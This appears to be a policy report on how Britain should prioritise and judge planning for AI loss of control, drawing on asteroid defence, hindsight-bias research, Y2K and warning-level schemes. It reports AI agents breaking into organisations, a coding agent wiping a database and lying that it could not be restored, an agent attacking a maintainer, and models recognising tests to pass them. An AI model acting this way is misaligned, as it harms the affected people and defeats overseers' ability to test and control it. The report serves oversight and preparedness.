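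In 1976, one member of the committee advising on vaccination wanted to make the vaccine and stockpile it instead. That would have cost much of the money but avoided nearly all the vaccine's injuries unless the disease returned. The equivalent for AI would be to prepare a data centre shutdown, including the legal order and the hospitals' backup arrangements, and carry it out only after somebody had confirmed the danger. The difficulty in both cases is that preparations help only if people can use them before the threat has spread.

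The cost of a plan should include the cost of false alarms. Suppose the £50 million programme led officials to shut down a data centre by mistake once every ten years, at a cost of £200 million each time. That would add £20 million to the average yearly cost and raise the lower break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.7%. The programme might still be worthwhile, but it would need a far stronger justification if mistaken shutdowns happened every year.

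### How the United States watches for asteroids

Planetary defence, the effort to find and, if necessary, deflect asteroids that might hit the Earth, shows that a government can prepare for a rare catastrophe without neglecting everything else. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the programme that searches for and tracks these objects had a budget of $41 million in the 2025 financial year. The office in charge had one full-time civil servant overseeing it, helped by a contractor, and since 2016 had averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time staff, mostly people who worked on it part-time.

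Planetary defence as a whole costs more than that. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for it, of which $266.3 million is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. NASA expected the total to fall to about $81 million in 2028, once it had paid for most of the telescope. NASA also spent $324.5 million on DART, the 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022).

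*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2023) traces the budget's growth from $3.3 million to $137.8 million in 15 years, so it has not been steady, as people sometimes describe it. Low funding also slowed the search for asteroids. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by April 2025 it had found about 45%. Funding constraints delayed a telescope for the search by two years and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. A very small team can maintain a capability but may take a long time to make it good.

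The most useful part of the comparison is probably how the office handled a false alarm. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. NASA already required officials to notify the rest of government of any object more than ten metres across with at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In late January 2025 three groups independently calculated that 2024 YR4 had passed that threshold (Borzych 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). Officials sent the notifications and astronomers kept observing. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, dropped below 1% two days later, and soon became negligible.

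The notification rule triggered more observation and required no evacuations. It worked even though wildfires forced one of NASA's main centres to shut down a server and a new administration did not yet know the procedure. An AI alarm could likewise start with calls to the developer and a few specialists, long before anyone considered switching off a data centre.

Asteroids are much easier to plan for than AI loss of control. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, each new observation usually reduces the uncertainty, and the asteroid doesn't react to being watched. In this case they also had almost eight years before the possible impact. The comparison gives no reason to think that $41 million would buy equally good warning of an escaped AI system. It does show that a government can take an improbable disaster seriously with very few staff. It also suggests that most of the money might go to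 detection, since nearly 90% of NASA's request was for a telescope to find dangerous asteroids.

### Attention, credibility and emergency powers

Planning for a loss of control would take up ministers' time, which is limited and doesn't appear in a budget. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that large exercises can distract ministers from more urgent business, though it thought the benefits were greater. Different AI problems already compete for this attention. When Burnham announced his Cabinet committee on AI in November 2026, he was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Many of the specialists needed for that review would probably also be needed to prepare for a loss of control. A new AI plan might therefore divert more effort from defending Britain against current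 cyberattacks than from flood planning.

False alarms can damage a government's credibility, which is harder to replace than money. Discover Magazine describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination" after 1976. A government that shut down a data centre over what turned out to be an ordinary software fault could face a similar backlash. Cloud companies might ask for proof before acting on the next alarm, and the delay could matter if that alarm was real. Repeated public warnings can also damage credibility, even if nobody acts on them, which is a reason to begin with quiet technical checks.

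Emergency powers can cost almost nothing to create, so they look like good value in a break-even calculation, but they could be among the most dangerous parts of a plan. A data centre that runs an AI model may also host newspapers, campaign groups and an opposition party's email. A minister who could close it based on a secret assessment would have a tempting way to silence critics, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the threat was invented. Even an honest minister might keep the powers in force for longer than necessary.

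The UK Covid-19 Inquiry faced a similar problem with lockdowns. It agreed that they should be a last resort, but wanted the government to consider them properly in advance and say openly which kinds of legal coercion it might use. For AI, Parliament could require independent technical confirmation where time allows, make every order expire after a few days unless a court or Parliament renews it, and compensate companies that officials shut down by mistake. These limits would take some legislative time to write and might slow a response slightly, but they would be easier to agree on now than during an emergency, when ministers would be asking for the widest powers they could get.

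## How to judge planners without hindsight

People who judge Britain's pandemic plans or America's swine flu vaccination know what happened next, but the officials in charge did not. Anyone judging how governments planned for loss of control will have the same advantage. The lack of a plan will look obviously negligent if an AI system escapes next year, and sensible if nothing happens for ten years. The decision would be the same in both cases, so a fair judgment can't depend on the outcome.

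### What knowing the outcome does to people's judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence giving the outcome. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

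Students who saw no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, and in all 24 comparisons students thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The effect was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which is a problem for anyone judging how officials handled a rare disaster. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

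Fischhoff then told 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how people who had not seen an ending would answer, and the gap was 8.7 points. A public inquiry attempts much the same task when it reconstructs what officials could have foreseen.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a successful 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, and two failures in 2024 and 2025. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in surgeons, physicians and voters, so it is probably real, but nobody can say how much it will distort a particular inquiry.

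In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested a decision much closer to emergency planning. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show about a drawbridge in Duluth. Paying someone to operate it through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood caused by debris under the bridge would cost $1 million. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The same break-even calculation applies to an AI programme.

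| Group | Task | Share favouring the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 students, before any flood | Decide whether to hire the operator | 24% |
| 26 students, after a flood | Decide whether the city was negligent not to | 57.7% |
| 25 students, after a flood, with a warning about hindsight | The same | 56.0% |

The participants were students deciding alone, and the groups' settings also differed. The first group attended a planning meeting, while the other two attended a trial, where people expect to find somebody to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the first group may have been the one that was wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The experiment shows that people judge the same precaution differently before and after a flood, but it does not show which judgment is better.

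The most useful result may be that the judge's warning in the third version made almost no difference. It told students to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The studies that did reduce the bias required people to write down reasons for other outcomes. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged "the handicap of hindsight" in its report, but an inquiry does not necessarily avoid the bias by promising to be careful.

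### Signals, noise and surprise

Fischhoff's experiments owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. In Safari Books Online's *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that the book showed how people came to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise. Signals are information that points to the coming attack, and noise is all the other information.

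American officials had intelligence that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor, but according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, they also had intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. No attack had followed earlier alarms, and planners struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The messages that mattered were easy to pick out only after the attack.

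The same mistake is already easy to make with the AI incidents of 2026. Anyone who knows about the break-in at Hugging Face will read the agent's earlier note about a missing file as the first sign that OpenAI's agents were learning to cooperate. In May the note was one oddity in the records of a large training programme, and an engineer could reasonably have thought it harmless.

Noise only partly excuses planners, though. Officials can also suffer from "a poverty of expectations", concentrating on a few familiar dangers and not looking for others, according to a passage published with Wohlstetter's book and reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. Wohlstetter herself thought governments should still plan, and Fischhoff quotes her as saying, "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it."

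The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganisation can prevent all intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Remedies such as worst-case analysis take up leaders' limited time or create new problems. Betts gives the example of David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October, but none came in May. After that, Elazar could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

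Richard Posner, the judge who published a dissent from the Commission's report in 2004, opposed its plan to centralise intelligence. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a review of his work, explains that he thought a single organisation would be more likely to settle on a single wrong view. He also thought the people best placed to dissent had reason not to, because an analyst who agrees with the group and turns out to be wrong shares the blame, while one who raises a false alarm is blamed alone.

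In his later book, quoted in Anderson's *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), Posner argues that a surprise attack may be more likely to succeed when it looks unlikely to, partly because defenders discount it and partly because there are so many unlikely attacks to consider. Defenders who can guard against ten obvious attacks can't also guard against a thousand far-fetched ones.

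This is a good defence of officials who failed to guess which far-fetched attack would come. It is a weaker defence of British officials on loss of control, because they had already singled out that danger and written scenarios for it. And if governments can't prevent surprise, they have more reason to prepare a response. Betts and Posner make it harder to blame governments for missing a warning, but they don't justify failing to decide in advance who would take charge.

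Not everyone accepts that intelligence failure is inevitable. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Georgetown University Press) compares failures with successes, using data on unsuccessful terrorist attacks against Americans, and concludes that intelligence could be much more reliable. Even if that conclusion is wrong, comparing the two is a better way to study the question than looking only at disasters.

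### The warnings that came to nothing

An inquiry normally starts with a disaster and works backwards, and it nearly always finds that somebody gave a warning. Suppose officials receive 200 serious warnings in a decade, each with a 1% chance of coming true. On average, two will. The inquiries into those two disasters will each find a memo that predicted the event, and the officials who ignored it will look foolish. But those officials also received 198 similar memos about events that never happened. To judge the officials fairly, an inquiry would need to look at some of those memos too, and ask what it would have cost to act on all 200 warnings.

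The same error can make officials who do nothing look good. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues came to him every year predicting war, and he always told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but his two mistakes were presumably the world wars.

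| | The disaster happens | The disaster does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Government prepared | Damage is limited, so people may think the danger was exaggerated | The preparation looks like a waste of money |
| Government did not prepare | An inquiry finds neglect | Hardly anyone asks, and the decision looks wise |

A decade without a disaster is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without it. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that rises to 99%. Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1, so someone who began undecided between the two should still be close to undecided.

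### The dispute over the year 2000 problem

Successful prevention is also hard to judge because it removes the evidence that it was needed. In the 1990s, engineers worried that programs that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. There were only minor problems on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or were never needed.

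Most people who worked on the Y2K problem think the work was necessary. According to Newsday, John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the problem, testified that he knew of nobody working on it who doubted that they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". Thomas (2017), who led an accounting firm's international Y2K work, complains that people took the quiet outcome as proof that the problem was a myth or a scam. Both men knew the repairs well and had an obvious interest in defending them.

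In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the Y2K spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or misdirected. Sceptics often point to countries such as Russia and South Korea, which did little and suffered little, but the comparison is poor because those countries benefited from repairs that software companies distributed worldwide.

Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) offers better evidence, because it covers systems that engineers had not fully repaired. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and none had serious problems. This mainly tests accounting and planning software. It is weaker evidence about equipment with the date built into its hardware, which would not reach 2000 until January.

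The two sides could probably have settled more of this if somebody had planned from the start to evaluate the programme. Writing in *Y2K* 25 years after the event, Quiggin says there was almost no serious research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The American government wrote a 30-page evaluation of a programme that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It called the repairs a success but also concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed.

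That last finding suggests a reasonable way to divide up the problem. A shop whose till prints the wrong date can repair it the next morning, while a power company may not be able to undo the damage from a failure so easily. Likewise, a firm can wait to see which minor AI agent incidents occur and then fix the causes, but waiting is a poor policy for loss of control, which is defined by how hard it is to reverse.

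### A fairer test

The law already has a standard for this. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of the research, explains that in many countries courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Courts also have to resist what *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls outcome bias, the assumption that people who cause accidents must have been careless. A juror could correctly estimate how likely the accident was beforehand and still blame the defendant because somebody got hurt.

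A fair judge of emergency planners would start with what officials knew at the time or could have found out with reasonable effort. Without the second part, a department could protect itself by never asking. The judge would then consider what officials could actually have done, because it is unfair to blame them for not taking a step that did not exist or would not have helped. Falkenrath (2004), a former White House official, criticised the 9/11 Commission in the review essay *The 9/11 Commission Report* for not explaining how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

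Finally, the judge would ask whether anybody compared the options. Officials who weighed an AI plan against flood defences and chose the flood defences for sensible reasons would pass, even if an AI system escaped the following week, while those who never made the comparison would fail whatever happened later. This will seem harsh to people who care mainly about results, but officials have much more control over how they make decisions than over what happens next.

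An inquiry could also hide the outcome from some of its reviewers. It might give experienced planners from another country a file of several old warnings, without saying which came true, and ask which they would have acted on. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar idea for trials but accept that jurors would almost certainly realize there had been an accident. Loss of control had not happened by December 2026, so people can still record their judgments about it without knowing the outcome.

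### Telling a priority from a default

A danger can rank low on a government's list because officials compared it with others or because nobody considered it. The two cases look similar from outside, but officials who made a real decision have usually written down a reason, made someone responsible for the risk, and set a date to review it. For most dangers, this record would take about a page. Governments needn't write one for every conceivable disaster, but they can reasonably do so for dangers they have publicly called serious.

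Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, give a reason to look for evidence of a decision rather than assume that somebody made one. They combined data on federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, across 3,141 American counties and similar areas. By following each county over time, they could separate the effect of spending from the county's usual politics. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, not for spending on preparedness.

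Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. They suggest several explanations, including that voters can't see the damage a project prevented and that its benefits may arrive after the president has left office.

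*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and his coauthors think voters may hear less about prevention, and that politicians underestimate how much the public wants it. But a politician who expects no credit for preparing has the same incentive to neglect it whether voters are indifferent or uninformed.

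These studies cover American natural disasters, so the $15 figure can't be used to estimate the value of an AI plan, and the studies can't show what happened in British government offices. They do show that governments can neglect worthwhile preparations for years without anyone concluding that the money was better spent elsewhere. Voters would be even less likely to notice a loss-of-control plan than a flood wall.

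### Britain's choices at three dates

The table gives the traces that the public could see at three points. Secret papers may contain better ones.

| | Stated reason | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None for leaving out loss of control | No one named for an emergency response | None |
| July 2026 | AI is a chronic risk | Science department keeps the scenarios | "Under review", with no date |
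| December 2026 | Known precautions would have stopped the summer's incidents, but a major one could outpace existing arrangements | Prime Minister's committee on AI, with no lead named for a response | None |

When the government published its survey of chronic risks in July 2025, most of the public evidence on loss of control came from laboratory experiments and forecasts. The disclosures about agents attacking real companies came a year later. A minister could fairly have ranked loss of control below floods and pandemics on the evidence available. But the government had already warned of the danger and paid for research into it, and its survey did not explain why loss of control belonged elsewhere. Judging by the public record, the government seems more likely to have given it low priority by default than by deliberate decision.

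By the time the new risk register came out in July 2026, the public evidence also included MI5's warning, users' reports of disobedient agents and the Delphi panel's estimates. The estimates had appeared only in June, too late to expect officials to rewrite the register around them. Critics also shouldn't count the break-in at Hugging Face against officials, because it was not yet public when the register came out.

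Even so, the government's explanation was incomplete. Jarvis's answer to Parliament in February had given the public a reason and said who was responsible for the risk, which was more than the public had a year earlier. But calling AI a chronic risk didn't explain what officials would do if an AI suddenly escaped. An MP had asked about this directly, and officials then had months to answer and needed no new evidence to do so. The charge of neglect is strongest at this date.

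By December 2026 the government had raised the priority by funding an incident team, starting work on a national response and setting up a Cabinet committee. The timing fits Healy and Malhotra's account, since the money came after the incidents had made the news. It also fits a government sensibly responding to new evidence, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

Less than five months had passed since OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, so it would be unfair to expect a finished plan. But ministers could have named a lead department and set a date for the plan. They had also published no comparison between this work and other emergencies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new spending is the right amount.

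## What evidence should change the priority

Officials can make their decisions easier to judge by saying in advance what would change their minds. Planners who work under deep uncertainty do this with signposts, which are observations they have agreed will trigger a review or a change of plan. The British government does not appear to have published any signposts for loss of control.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

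An observation is evidence of a danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A smoke alarm that sounds in every fire is much less informative if it also sounds whenever someone makes toast.

Suppose an official puts the chance of a loss of control in the next five years at 0.5%, which scores 2 out of 5 on the UK Government scale. An incident then happens that is five times as likely in a world heading for a loss of control as in one that isn't. The official should multiply the odds by five, from 0.5 to 99.5 to 2.5 to 99.5. This gives a probability of about 2.5% and raises the score to 3. If the incident were only 1.5 times as likely, the estimate would rise to about 0.75% and the score would stay at 2.

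The smaller figure probably suits most incidents in test environments with reduced safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A capable model given an impossible task might do that in many futures where people never lose control of AI. The incidents of summer 2026 were more serious because agents reached other organisations, but they also happened in tests that encouraged hacking.

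A serious enough incident in ordinary use could justify the larger figure, such as an agent copying itself to computers its operators did not control while its normal safeguards were switched on. But an agent that deletes somebody's emails should get a figure close to one, because careless software is common whether or not a loss of control is coming.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Three incidents that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 3.4 and raise the estimate to 1.7%, enough to move it up a band. The summer's three reports were not fully independent, so multiplying their factors would count some of the evidence more than once.

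Officials who would raise their estimate after an incident must also lower it when no incident happens. Suppose a serious incident in ordinary use had a 50% chance of occurring in any year if a loss of control were coming, and a 10% chance if not. A year without one would then have a 50% chance in the first case and 90% in the second, so it should cut the odds of a loss of control by nearly half. One such year would take the estimate from 0.5% to about 0.28%, and a second to about 0.15%, which scores 1.

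Quiet years are strong evidence of low risk only if somebody would notice the incidents and report them. If half went unreported, two quiet years would lower the estimate only to about 0.31%. Sceptics therefore have a good reason to support mandatory reporting, since without it quiet years do little to support their view.

People who start with very different estimates of the risk will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds by five moves one person from 0.05% to 0.25% and another from 9% to 33%. But they could agree on how much a particular kind of incident should count. It is better to ask them before one happens, because hindsight would affect their answers later.

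### When waiting for proof is safe

A government can safely wait for clearer evidence only if it would still have time to prepare a response after the first clear sign of danger.

Nobody can directly measure how much warning a loss of control would give, but the pace of AI progress gives a rough idea of how quickly the situation could change. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original data as about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The update shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and put the time horizon of the best model it covered at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

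Governments build more slowly than that. The AI Security Institute, one of the faster examples, was created in 2023 and tested more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. After the Covid-19 inquiry reported in July 2024, the UK Government worked on its method of assessing risks for almost a year and then wrote that "we must go further". Laws also take time to come into force after they pass. Based on the start dates in Mengesha and colleagues, California's reporting duties took about three months, New York's will take about a year, and one set in the EU's AI Act took just over two years.

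Suppose a response takes two years to build and the government starts when the best agents can do five-hour tasks. When the response is ready, agents will be doing tasks of about 54 hours if time horizons double every seven months, or about 240 hours if they double every 131 days. A plan based on what agents could do at the start might be badly out of date.

Specialists disagree about whether the faster pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts of software ability that looked much too conservative a month later, which suggests that even people who work on these measurements every day can overestimate how much time is left.

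But an AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more likely to escape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its measure does not show how long an agent can act on its own. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and agents do worse at messier work. The measure has also become less reliable for the strongest models. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Several recent models had no result. Officials who relied on this measure alone could miss progress as it became more important.

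Waiting also has some value, because a government that builds early may prepare for the wrong kind of system, and another year of incidents would show it what responders need. The sensible compromise is to do the slow, inexpensive parts first, such as drafting a law, listing specialists and making agreements with cloud companies. That might cut the remaining building time from two years to six months, so ministers could wait another 18 months before deciding whether to pay for the rest. Circuit-breakers are an exception because, as Gruetzemacher points out, they have to be in place before the incident they are meant to stop.

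### Warning levels

The most developed set of warning signs comes from the Institute for Security and Technology. The set adapts a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military build-ups. Its indicators are behaviours to look for, and an indication is a documented case of one.

Besides scheming, manipulation and deception, the institute's indicators include resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, and gradually drifting from safe behaviour. The last is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal but still does well in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

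| Level | What observers would have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
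| 5 | Failed containment and harm on a large scale |

Developers are best placed to observe most of these behaviours. Cloud companies could see some attempts to acquire resources, such as unexpected network connections or requests for extra permissions. Governments would depend on what developers and cloud companies chose to tell them or were required to disclose.

The levels are hard to apply because the wording doesn't make clear whether an incident must meet just one of the Level 4 conditions or all of them. The coding agent that wiped a production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that nobody could restore the data. The institute finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. With those three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, the case fits much of Level 4, although people contained it quickly. A government that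 mobilised a national response at Level 4 could therefore end up doing so for a software accident.

The summer's incidents are also hard to place on the scale, because they began in tests, which suggests Level 1, but the agents reached real organisations. The institute takes no position on the current level. Before using the scale, a government would need to add measures of how large an incident was and how easily people could recover from it.

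The institute also warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond. Preparation should therefore start at Levels 2 and 3, when officials could check that they have the right phone numbers and rehearse a shutdown. Both steps would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

### Escalation criteria

Warning levels describe the general situation, but officials also have to decide how to respond to particular incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination. Three kinds of event would trigger coordination immediately, even if nobody had yet been harmed: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss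 of control over its model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

The other criteria include how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether several small incidents share a cause. Assessors also consider whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technology and repair the damage to society. These questions suit loss of control well, since its definition depends on how hard recovery would be.

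Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. An alert seems about right. The behaviour was worrying and happened outside a laboratory, but there was no sign that it was spreading, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

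An alleged plot to use the poison ricin received no response because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring that confirmation first is reasonable for a list of AI incidents, but it is a weakness in emergency planning. If an escaped system caused a power cut, engineers might spend the first day treating it as an ordinary fault or cyberattack. Officials would need to be able to escalate when they suspect AI is involved and correct the record later.

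Gomez and colleagues also found that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. Clear criteria will not help if developers don't share what they know. The test was also small, with ten cases, and the team made the judgments itself.

In the study, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring continuing harms from AI, such as psychological harm to users, the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. Applying this method to AI agents could greatly improve the evidence on them. It would mean counting serious incidents per million tasks rather than in total, so that growing use did not look like worsening behaviour. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and collect enough data for a baseline.

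### If-then commitments for governments

An if-then commitment goes further than an alert because it specifies the response. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that if a model has a particular dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay its work if they aren't ready. People who think the capability is near and people who think it will never arrive can both support such a commitment, since the second group expects it to require little more than testing.

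Tests can't show exactly when a model crosses such a line, so Karnofsky recommends having the commitment take effect earlier, when the capability appears close. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such a commitment. A harm that has already occurred could also trigger one. Transformer describes a proposal to match policies in advance to both capabilities and demonstrated harms.

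AI companies were the first to adopt commitments of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need them too, and must know well before a threshold is reached who will act and with what authority. The British government, for example, might commit to putting a named department in charge, and requiring the developer to hand over its records, if a developer could not account for every running copy of an advanced model within 24 hours. To leave a buffer before that threshold, the department might start work after any large, unexplained transfer of data out of the developer's systems.

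Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions and remain subject to the courts. It also wants countries to draft agreements before they are ready to sign them. For example, American officials led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Having a draft then helped those countries move quickly.

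Recent American proposals show how easily legislators can create emergency powers without specifying the evidence needed to use them. In November 2026, California's governor recommended a power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a federal power to stop models that posed a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet either standard. Neither proposal was law. Legislators may reasonably want to leave room for judgment, but they could at least list examples of evidence that would normally be enough.

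A vague condition also invites arguments after the event. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a system showed "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, so developers should pause now. The argument exposes a real weakness in signposts, because people can pass one after another and keep finding reasons not to act. But choosing the 2020 rule today, knowing what models went on to do, is a fairly clear case of hindsight. The rule would also have been a poor one in 2020, because "what looks like" deception includes some very minor behaviour.

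*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that powerful states commit to act once someone finds a dangerous capability, but the country that finds it first might prefer to keep quiet. Even companies' published thresholds differ, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Karnofsky also acknowledges that commitments of this kind suit prevention better than response. A government would therefore need to specify which incidents, as well as which capability thresholds, should change the priority.

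### Models that suspect a test

All three proposals rely partly on tests, which are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results that the AI Security Institute obtained with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who only searched its answers for signs of suspicion would have missed most of this awareness.

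A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when it passes one. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass should then cut the odds that a model is dangerous by about two thirds. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass should cut those odds by only about 5%.

A bad result can also mislead, because a model may break the rules only because it thinks the situation is artificial and nobody will suffer. Anthropic's models apparently did this when they broke into real organisations. Such behaviour is still dangerous, since a model can mistake a real situation for an artificial one, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do the same in a hospital it believed was real.

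Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Companies may resist giving this access for commercial and security reasons, so a government that wants the evidence will probably have to negotiate access or require it.

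Officials shouldn't depend on tests alone. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the AI Security Institute, treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside testing before release. If tests become less reliable, officials will have to get more of their evidence from records of ordinary use.

### What should raise the priority and what should lower it

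A fair list of evidence should include observations that would raise the priority and observations that would lower it. The table pairs observations about the same question and lists the preparation that each would mainly affect.

| Subject | Should raise the priority | Should lower it | Preparation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | An agent with normal safeguards copies itself beyond its operators' control | Several years of wide use without a serious incident, with good reporting | Standing response team |
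| Exercises | Responders find a gap that a dedicated plan could fix | Existing cyber plans contain the system | Named lead and further exercises; size of the team |
| Known precautions | Serious incidents become more frequent despite them | They keep working on much stronger models | Standing team and duties on developers |
| Pace of AI | Hacking and other relevant abilities keep doubling within months | Progress in them stalls for several years | How soon to build the team |
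| Safety methods | Inspection shows that a highly capable model is hiding dangerous aims | Tests reliably predict how stronger models behave in real use | Restrictions on AI development |

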